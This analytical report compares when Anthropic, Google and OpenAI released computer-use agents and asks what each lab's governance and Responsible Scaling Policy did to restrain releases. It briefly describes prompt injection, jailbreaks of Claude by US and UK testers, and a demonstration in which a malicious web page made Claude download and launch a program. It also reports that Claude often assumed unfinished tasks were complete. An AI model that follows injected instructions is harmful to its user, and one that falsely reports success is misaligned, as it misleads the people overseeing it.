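# Computer-use and coding agents at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: who released first, and what it shows about corporate structure

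## The three labs, their legal forms and what Anthropic had said about restraint

AI agents are systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human input between steps. Between October 2024 and mid-2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released agents that operate a computer or that write and run code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first of the three to offer the public a model that could operate a desktop, and it was early with a coding agent. It also presents itself as the safety-focused lab, and its founders designed its legal form to protect a public mission from commercial pressure. Whether its early releases conflict with that mission depends on what the legal form can do and on what Anthropic had promised.

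### Agents and their hazards

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the total from an emailed invoice into a spreadsheet. The agent's software takes a screenshot, which shows an open inbox (observe). A language model generates the next step from the image, such as opening the supplier's message (decide), and the software turns that step into a mouse click (act). Another screenshot shows whether the message opened (check). If a pop-up got in the way, the next step is to close it. The loop runs until the total is in the right cell, or until the agent gives up or wrongly reports success.

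That example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. A coding agent works in the same kind of loop, reading and editing files and running commands and tests until it has finished a programming task. A coding agent can check its work more easily because tests pass or fail, whereas a model using a computer has to work out from a screenshot whether anything went wrong.

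Language models take in the user's request and everything they read afterwards as one stream of text, and they don't reliably distinguish the two. Somebody who controls a web page can therefore hide an instruction in it for any visiting agent to email the user's files to a stranger. Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in content an agent reads to divert it from what its user asked. It is more dangerous when the agent holds the user's logins, because the agent can then send the email, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

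Developers have two blunt defences. A sandbox isolates the agent and limits which files and networks it can reach, so that a hijacked agent can steal or break little. A confirmation prompt requires the user's approval before the agent takes an action, such as paying for something. Both make the agent less useful, since one that can reach nothing, or that asks about everything, saves the user little work. Someone at the lab has to decide how much of each to build in and whether the result is fit to release.

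### Who can formally stop a release

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, defines that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

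The balancing duty gives directors wide discretion. Delaware law protects a director's decision if the director is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve the result. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty. A PBC's board may therefore delay a profitable product for the public's sake with less fear of a lawsuit than an ordinary board would have, but it is not required to do so.

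Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no equity in the company but elects part of its board. The design calls for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic told investors that this stock carries no general vote and no economic rights. In September 2023, the company said the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. By October 2024, they had chosen one director, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent.

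None of this gave the trustees a say over particular products. Those decisions fell under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or RSP, which ties safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, made the "ultimate determination" of whether a model had stayed clear of the policy's danger thresholds, and they also decided any question about deployment. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the supporting report with the board and the trust. No clause in the policy let either body refuse, although a board can always overrule or dismiss its chief executive under ordinary company law.

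Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer that month from Sam McCandlish, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post announcing the new text. Both men are co-founders, as is the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October 2024, therefore, two founders, Kaplan and Amodei, held the formal power to keep a Claude model off the market. The trustees could do so only indirectly, by changing the directors whose seats they controlled and hoping that the new board would instruct the chief executive.

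When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it kept the trust and created a special share for Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders. The trust's share now elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC's share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot elect any director against the wishes of the founders and trustees. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained, so Amodei alone does not control it.

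Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the whole prospectus, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expected the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and thought that it still looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Earlier critics accepted that the trust had formal control over board seats but doubted that it had much influence in practice. They pointed to long delays before it appointed a director and to a long period with only three trustees. An Anthropic employee answered that there was no deadline for appointments and that taking some months to find the right person was fine.

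OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2024 the nonprofit's board still controlled both. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states that its primary duty is to humanity and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and help it instead, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Releases fell under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that grades models by risk and sets conditions for deployment. Executives made those decisions, and the board could reverse them. In September 2024 OpenAI also gave a board committee on safety and security, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the authority to delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

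Such authority may be less effective under pressure. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalized, and its for-profit arm became a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have contested the change, but they let it proceed in return for terms on safety. Kolter's committee stayed with the Foundation and can require OpenAI to halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

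Google DeepMind has no comparable mechanism. Google formed the unit in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, with its own Google Brain team. Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal status, but the talks ended without one in 2021. Internal councils review models, and in May 2024 Google published a Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, but both the councils and the framework are part of Google's management. The power to stop a Google agent lies with Demis Hassabis, who runs the unit, his boss Sundar Pichai and, above them, Alphabet's board. This structure has been broadly the same since October 2024.

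In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) rated Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation" or Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", and suggested that some investors might value the stock lower because of it. That ranking is hard to defend on the narrower question of who can stop a product. OpenAI has also had a PBC since October 2025, so the form no longer sets Anthropic apart. On paper, a committee outside OpenAI's management can block a particular model, which Anthropic's trustees could not do under the 2024 policy.

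Anthropic's trustees are at least financially independent of the company. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, owns about a quarter of the company it supervises, and at the recapitalization nearly the same people sat on both boards.

### Three versions of the structure claim

The structure claim is that a lab's legal form and governance restrain what it deploys. People who argue about it often mean different things.

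In the strong version, a lab's structure makes it release risky capabilities later than its rivals. Amodei came close to this on the day of the listing, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not compare Anthropic with its rivals, and a company that became confident quickly could keep this promise and still release first. Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the prospectus. He thinks Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will not slow the frontier unless the whole industry does.

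In the middle version, a lab can release first, and its structure shows in narrower access, better testing and fuller disclosure. This is closest to how Anthropic has described its own strategy. Its 2024 policy called its approach a "proof of concept" for balancing innovation with safety, and expressed the hope that other labs and eventually regulators would copy it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the prospectus similarly describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Some outside defenders go further, arguing that when people who worry about AI avoid frontier work, they delay it only a little and mainly leave it to people who do not worry.

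The weak version of the claim is that corporate structure constrains a lab only at catastrophic-risk thresholds, and that below them the lab behaves like any other company with a product to sell. Anthropic (2023) wrote something very similar in the first edition of its policy, noting that the commitments related mainly to future, more powerful models and did not alter current uses of Claude or the company's existing products.

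If the strong version holds, Anthropic should have released its agents after Google and OpenAI released theirs. If only the middle version holds, the relevant evidence is who got access, what tests the lab ran beforehand and how much it published about failures, rather than the order of release. The weak version implies nothing about an agent whose underlying model is far from being able to help anyone build a weapon.

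In every version, it is also hard to tell whether the corporate structure held a product back, because a founder's convictions can do so without a trust or a charter, and the two causes look the same from outside. Anthropic does warn investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests over the short, medium or long term, according to the filing that The Straits Times described. Such warnings are standard in a prospectus, and this one proves only that the company's lawyers thought such decisions possible.

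### What Anthropic had said about pushing the frontier

The case for the strong version begins with the first Claude. Anthropic finished training it in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), published in March, the month Claude became generally available, explained the decision. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it generally did not publish capabilities work. It also wrote that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

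The essay reports one past decision and states a general aim, but makes no promise about later models. It also argues that serious safety research needs access to the most capable systems, which is a reason to build them.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, nevertheless cited the delay as an example of a company giving up an early commercial advantage to show restraint. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report's comparison of the two companies annoyed Altman in the weeks before the board dismissed him.

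A stronger belief about Anthropic's restraint spread by conversation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, according to people who read a post of his before it disappeared. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a more detailed account, based on his memory of a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would spend heavily on scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier to study them, but give the public access only to second-best models. It would wait for someone else to raise the level before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without feeding a race.

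Branwen thought the record up to then fitted Anthropic's stated restraint. Claude 2, released in 2023, accepted longer inputs than any other decent model, but it was plainly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a younger lab with less money and computing power would have released second-best models in 2023 whatever its policy was.

Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and published benchmark results in which the largest model, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the tests shown. People who had believed in the second-best policy asked what had happened to it. Anthropic staff replied that no such commitment had ever existed. One researcher at the company, who had been in AI safety circles since before it was founded, wrote that he had basically never heard of the idea before Claude 3 and could recall a single third-hand mention. He said colleagues had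 certainly discussed being careful about when to release models, but he had always understood this as strategy, not a commitment. He attributed the belief to honest miscommunication as the idea passed from person to person. Other employees conceded in conversation that holding back might have been the company's de facto priority a couple of years earlier, though not a policy.

Their critics did not accept that this settled the matter. One reported that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the belief as widespread in 2022. The researcher said he already knew of that exchange and the critic had mischaracterized it. Another critic suggested that listeners might have read too much into loose talk, that Amodei might have changed his mind, or that he might have kept his wording vague on purpose because it reassured people whose support he needed. This critic thought even an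 innocent misunderstanding was serious, given how much money the company was raising and from whom. Another suggestion was that the intention had been real until about the middle of 2022 and lapsed when ChatGPT set off open competition. The dates do not quite fit, since Branwen's conversation took place in late October, but ChatGPT appeared only a month later, so the account needs only a small adjustment.

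Amodei probably said something about holding back, and said it to people who mattered, since two listeners have compatible memories of it. The evidence does not show that he made a commitment. Nobody has produced a document, and the surviving accounts are recollections, or reports of recollections, of private talks held before the company had any written policy on deployment.

The dispute matters less to the claim about corporate structure than its intensity suggests. Even if Branwen's account is exact, the second-best policy was an intention of the chief executive, which he could drop without a vote. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 RSP contains a clause about staying behind rivals, and the purpose that binds Anthropic's directors does not mention the frontier. The trust, which Anthropic did not present to the public until 2023, was not what held back the first Claude in 2022.

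### The Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024

The commitments Anthropic did put in writing depended on its own safeguards, not on what rivals had released. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in September 2023, dealt with catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The central commitment was to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level.

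The second version, in force from 15 October 2024, kept that idea but redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards. Every Anthropic model was then at ASL-2, which required the company, among other things, to publish an account of each significant new model, train its models to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, provide a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and keep security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers.

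A model moved up to ASL-3 if Anthropic could not show that it was safely below two capability thresholds. The first was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Testers were to compare what an attacker with money and up to a year could do with the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. The second was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to dramatically speed up progress in AI research. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines raw computing power with better algorithms and techniques, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It defined a dramatic speedup as two years of that growth in one year, which is a factor of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000.

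The procedure started with a quick check. A model needed full testing if it was notably more capable than the last one to go through it, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' accumulation of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Full testing had four parts:

- a map of the most likely ways in which someone could cause a catastrophe with the model;
- tests designed to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
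- a serious effort to draw those skills out, using versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model;
- an informal forecast of how far results would improve before the next round.

The findings went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the findings could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, the company had to act as though it had.

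ASL-3 required much more. Before deployment, Anthropic would have to have its own testers attack the model and show that realistic adversaries were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. It would also have to find and fix breaches quickly, and protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it) against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5 to 10% of all employees. If the company could not meet the standard at once, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model.

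Agents had only a marginal place in this scheme. The 2023 policy had treated early signs of autonomous replication, meaning a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that a self-sustaining system would need to perform, as one of the two triggers for ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that trigger into a checkpoint, defined as the ability to complete independently a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically trigger ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original trigger before it understood the threats well, and now believed that capabilities at that level did not require the higher standard. It listed cyber operations, the other area in which an agent that runs commands might do great harm, for continuing assessment but set no threshold.

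The revision also treated competitors differently. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic had said that when it measured the risk its models added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. A 2024 footnote says that if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the ground that its own contribution to the total risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The two footnotes are compatible, since the first is about measuring risk and the second about an emergency. But the second makes Anthropic's restraint partly dependent on what competitors do, and it does so at the catastrophic thresholds, where the policy should hold even on the weak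 version of the structure claim.

The board could amend the policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the change. It had to consult the trust but did not need its agreement. Anthropic amended the policy several times, most extensively in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026. In the 2024 version, the company committed to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports and to commission a yearly third-party review. The reviewer would check whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Employees could report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board.

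These arrangements did not cover the ordinary hazards of an agent, such as a hijacked browser session, a deleted folder or an unwanted purchase, which come nowhere near causing thousands of deaths. For harms short of catastrophe, Anthropic pointed to its usage policy and to enforcement by its trust and safety staff, which gave the trustees and the board no special role. Anthropic released computer use one week after the revised policy took effect. To satisfy the capability thresholds, it had to show that the underlying model was well short of being able to help build a weapon or do a researcher's job, but not that the model could resist a malicious web page.

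## Anthropic releases computer use, October 2024

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, a feature it called computer use. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and said Anthropic was releasing it early to get feedback from developers.

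### How it worked

Developers had to provide the computer and run a program that passed messages between it and the model. The software developer Simon Willison tried the feature on the day it came out, using Anthropic's demonstration code, and described the test in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). The code sets up a Linux desktop in a container, a walled-off environment on the user's machine, and shows it in a browser next to a chat window. Willison asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans, and it succeeded on the first attempt.

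The program and Claude worked in the usual agent loop. Claude responded to a screenshot with a command, such as a left click at specific pixel coordinates, and the program carried it out.

The new capability was giving the coordinates of items on a screen. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could describe a screenshot but could not reliably locate a button on it. *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude counts how many pixels the cursor has to move vertically and horizontally, and that training it to count accurately was critical. Anthropic advised developers against using screenshots larger than 1280 by 800 pixels.

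Besides letting Claude control the mouse, Anthropic defined a tool for editing files and another for running commands, so Claude could sometimes complete a task in fewer steps than clicking through menus would take. Willison had Claude install missing software and write, compile and run small programs.

*The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang et al., 2024), a case study from the National University of Singapore, reports that Claude perceived the desktop only through screenshots, without the underlying code of a web page. It could therefore work with closed commercial software that has no interface for other programs. It kept earlier screenshots as context and took a new one only when it needed one, which saved time and money.

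Anthropic trained Claude to use computers on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software, and they saw the model correct itself and retry when it hit an obstacle. For safety reasons, they gave it no internet access during training, but the public version could go online, as Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* noted.

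### Scores and admitted failures

Anthropic tested the feature on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Each task comes with a prepared starting state and a script that checks the result. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks using only screenshots. The next-best screenshot-only system completed 7.7% according to one of Anthropic's posts and 7.8% according to the other. OSWorld also allows systems to receive a text description of what is on the screen, but the comparison left those systems out.

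The standard test stops an agent after 15 steps. When Anthropic allowed 50 steps and improved the prompt, the score rose to 22.0%. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document published with the model, breaks the results down by type of task:

| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office software | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
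| Everyday applications | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Professional software | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Work across several applications | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

The drop on operating-system tasks probably means little, since the margin of error on both figures is about 20 points either way. The score for tasks across several applications is more telling, because this is the tedious office work that computer use was supposed to take over. Even with 50 steps, Claude failed nearly nine in ten of these tasks. Agents released in 2025 and 2026 scored far higher.

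Anthropic was open about Claude's failures. Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and one of the two posts lists dragging as an action it could not yet attempt, although the tool Anthropic supplied had a command for it. Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it missed notifications that appeared and vanished between two screenshots. While staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

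### Who could use it, and in what sense it was first

Anthropic offered computer use as a public beta to developers through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, but did not include it in the ordinary Claude app. Google was therefore selling developers access to a rival's computer-use model before it had released one of its own. Anthropic said Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company had already begun exploring the feature. Replit was using it to test apps while its own product built them for users.

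The release was open to the public. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a database of agents hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records no identity checks or other restrictions on customers. The practical limits were technical skill and money. One newsletter writer paid $4 for a 15-minute business-research task, according to Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024).

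Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". The claim covers only frontier models and public betas, and researchers had been building agents of this kind for years. Hu and colleagues trace them back to WebGPT, an OpenAI research system from 2021 that answered questions by browsing the web, and list many later ones, including CogAgent and ScreenAgent, that worked from images of the screen. The runner-up on OSWorld is further evidence that such agents already existed. Hu and colleagues thought the advance was that Claude went straight from an instruction and a screenshot to an action, without extra software to label the parts of the screen or a reference plan to follow.

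Other companies were also developing commercial agents. Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived* counted Anthropic among dozens of companies building them, including start-ups promising "AI co-workers", and Microsoft announced ten automations for its business software that same day. *Anthropic's latest AI update can use a computer on its own*, a Verge article reposted by Ask Studies (2024), reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all had products that could look at a user's screen but had not widely released tools that could act on it. Axios reported that OpenAI was believed to be working on something similar.

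The words "frontier" and "public beta" limit Anthropic's claim by excluding research prototypes and anything a competitor had working privately. Anthropic claimed only to be the first leading lab to open computer use to outside developers in general, not to have invented it. This report asks what a lab's structure restrains, so the relevant first is the first decision to deploy.

### Safeguards

Anthropic considered three kinds of catastrophe and concluded that the model, including computer use, still belonged at ASL-2. It reasoned that the ability to click buttons would not make up for missing knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. Computer use might let a novice hacker run ready-made scripts, but Anthropic thought anyone who needed that much help would know too little to pose an extreme threat. To assess autonomy, the company tested the model's software engineering instead, because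 it did not consider using a screen a necessary step towards that skill. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%.

The policy did not require the full round of testing, because the upgrade fell below its threshold for improvement over earlier models. Anthropic tested for catastrophic risk anyway and worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent assessment.

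Anthropic also gave early access to the model to the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), government bodies set up to test advanced models. They sent Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published them four weeks after it. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the two had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* found that the model performed about as well as its best competitors or somewhat better. It solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the easier "apprentice" tasks in the British set, it solved 36%, against 29%. When the American institute asked agents to improve other machine-learning models, Claude achieved 57% of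 the possible improvement and the next best model achieved 48%.

Both institutes also tried jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using attacks that were already public, and the British testers reported that they could do so routinely. They added that other companies' models had shown the same weakness.

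This testing offers limited reassurance. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against reading the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. The agents they built also worked through text, using a command line, Python, file editing and, for the hacking tasks, software that takes programs apart. None of these tools involved looking at a screenshot and clicking, so the institutes tested the new model but not the new feature in the form that customers got.

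Anthropic's testers examined the feature for ordinary misuse. They identified mass account creation, mass content distribution, evasion of age checks and abusive form-filling as risks, but considered none imminent. The company built classifiers, automatic filters that detect when a customer is using the feature and whether harm is occurring. A US presidential election was two weeks away, so Anthropic monitored requests related to it and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. It also promised not to train future models on the screenshots it received. The upgraded model was more permissive in conversation, however. On one standard test, it correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, and wrongly refused about half as many harmless ones.

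The defences against prompt injection were less extensive. Anthropic trained the model on examples of such attacks and wrote that it was now better at recognizing them, but gave no figure in the addendum for how often they still worked. It warned in its documentation that Claude would sometimes follow commands on a web page even if they conflicted with the user's instructions. It told developers to run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the real one), keep sensitive data away from it, restrict which websites it could reach and have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

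These precautions amount to a sandbox and a confirmation prompt, but they were only advice. The demonstration code followed part of it by running in a container, but developers did not have to do the same. Hu and colleagues found the container too limiting for their research, and within weeks they published their own framework, which let Claude control an ordinary Windows or Mac computer directly. They watched Claude throughout their own tests, but others who downloaded the framework did not have to.

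### Anthropic's argument for releasing early

Anthropic argued that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills, rather than giving it new ones, so the immediate concern was present-day harm. Later models might pose catastrophic risks that require ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and computer use could make those risks worse. Anthropic judged it better to introduce the feature while its models needed only ASL-2 safeguards, and to start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high", than to wait and add it to a much more dangerous model.

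The argument holds only if the harms are small for now. Anthropic judged that they were, based on its ASL-2 finding and, for the election, its view that computer use was not advanced enough to add much to existing risks. An agent that fails at about six in seven desktop tasks is a poor tool for a criminal who wants to work at scale. But that only addresses harm to society, and one hijacked session could still be serious for the person whose files were on the machine.

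Anthropic also had to assume that it would learn things from deployment that it could not learn from testing. It wrote that learning from the first deployments would help it understand the potential and the implications of more capable systems. The assumption is plausible for prompt injection, because outside attackers may have ideas that a lab's own testers do not. But Anthropic did not say in either post what findings would lead it to restrict or withdraw the feature.

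Anthropic only implied the remaining premise, that the capability would come anyway. It compared releasing computer use now with releasing it later in a more dangerous model, and did not discuss leaving it out altogether. It called the skill "the next frontier" and expected rapid improvement. Some outside commentators stated the premise explicitly. One, though nervous about the feature, accepted that a sufficiently advanced model was always going to be able to use a computer if people gave it permission, and thought an early release might alert those who never believe in a capability until they see it. He still found it strange that Anthropic, of all companies, had gone first. Another thought the feature posed no more existential danger than progress in robotics, but worried that it would draw attention and money to AI and increase competition.

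Anthropic's stated safety argument was about how dangerous Claude was and did not depend on what rivals had released, so it would have been just as good a reason to release second. Anthropic also left its commercial motive out of the argument. It had earlier told investors in a pitch that it intended to build AI for virtual assistants that could do research, answer emails and handle other back-office jobs, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic’s new AI model can control your PC*.

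Journalists noticed the tension at once. Sherwood News said Anthropic was defending its decision to release the tool before it fully understood how people could misuse it. Axios wrote that Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI, though it presented itself as the more cautious company. Axios took this as a sign that both companies now thought the way to make AI safe was to get it to developers and the public quickly.

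### What users and security researchers found

Early users were impressed but wary. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tried the feature before its release, asked Claude for a high-school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*. Claude downloaded the book, looked up lesson plans and the relevant teaching standards, and filled in a spreadsheet while he did other things. He saw no obvious errors. But when he had it play a simple computer game, one mistake led to many more until he had to step in. According to Platformer, he concluded that the agent could handle a variety of tasks with some success, but not reliably enough for him to delegate work to it routinely. Willison's tests went well, apart from a Sudoku that Claude filled with invalid numbers.

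Hu and colleagues tested Claude more systematically. They gave it 20 tasks on 12 websites and programs, from forwarding an email to running a daily mission in a video game, and judged 16 of them successful. That 80% isn't comparable to the 14.9% on OSWorld, because the researchers chose the tasks themselves and, for the games, spelled out nearly every click in advance.

The failures are more informative than the rate. When asked to find Formula 1 on a sports website, Claude went to the account page and reached a login screen instead of scrolling down the menu that contained the item. When it did scroll, it used the Page Up and Page Down keys, which broke the page into disconnected views. In two of the four failures it misjudged its own work, and Hu and colleagues noted that it often assumed a task was complete when it was not. A person who has walked away from the computer, as Mollick did,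 cannot easily catch this mistake.

Anthropic's documentation warned about prompt injection from the first day. Soon after the release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could get Claude to download and launch a program. The attack required no great skill, and Willison, who added the result to his post, remarked on how easy it was.

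## Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator, December 2024 to January 2025

Google and OpenAI were already building their own agents when Anthropic released computer use. Google announced Project Mariner seven weeks later, on 11 December 2024, and OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. Both companies started with a restricted group of users, whereas Anthropic had opened its feature to developers generally. Before Operator's release, people at OpenAI had complained that Anthropic was being careless.

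### Rival agents already in development

OpenAI had talked publicly about agents before Anthropic's release. At the start of October 2024, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told the Financial Times that 2025 would be the year agents "finally hit the mainstream", according to ITPro's *OpenAI could be plotting a foray into the world of AI agents*. OpenAI also demonstrated a voice assistant that ordered fruit by telephone.

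The best evidence about Operator is Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024), published on 13 November. A person familiar with the matter said OpenAI's leaders had told staff at a meeting that day to expect a January release, as a research preview and through the developer API. OpenAI had several agent projects under way, and the one nearest completion was a general-purpose tool that carried out tasks in a web browser.

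Anthropic had released computer use only three weeks earlier, on 22 October. OpenAI could hardly have conceived, trained and nearly finished Operator in that time, so work on it almost certainly began before Anthropic's release, although Bloomberg gave no starting date.

Google's agent had also leaked. In mid-November, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024), which the site updated as the story developed, described a Google project called Jarvis, an assistant for shopping and booking travel in Chrome. Google planned to launch it in December alongside a new Gemini model. Jarvis was probably the code name for Mariner, which closely fits that description.

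These reports support an unstated premise of Anthropic's argument for an early release, that agents of this kind were coming anyway. They don't show that Google and OpenAI would have kept to the same dates if Anthropic had waited. Bloomberg also mentioned a different pressure on all the labs, which were getting diminishing returns from their costly efforts to build more advanced models and so had reason to look for something new to sell.

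### Project Mariner

Mariner was a Chrome extension built on Gemini 2.0, which Google announced on the same day. The user typed a request into a side panel, and Mariner scrolled, typed and clicked in the open tab while listing its steps in the panel. Mariner used the page's text, code and forms as well as screenshots, while Claude worked from screenshots alone.

Google gave Mariner only to "trusted testers". It confined the agent to the active tab, so Mariner could not work in the background. Mariner also had to ask for final approval before sensitive actions such as a purchase. These limits mattered because Mariner ran in the tester's own browser, where they might already be logged in to email or a shop. Google said it was training the model to put the user's instructions ahead of any it found on a web page, but gave no figure for how often that worked.

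Google reported that Project Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. In one task, the agent has to find a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site, complete it without logging in and report its score. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, acknowledges that most of the tasks are relatively simple. The websites also change over time, so two companies that run the benchmark a month apart are running slightly different tests.

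Claude scored 56% on WebVoyager, according to cybertechmag's *OpenAI launches Operator* (2025). Mariner was therefore much better at simple browsing, although it had the advantage of reading the page's code and, unlike Claude, worked only in the browser.

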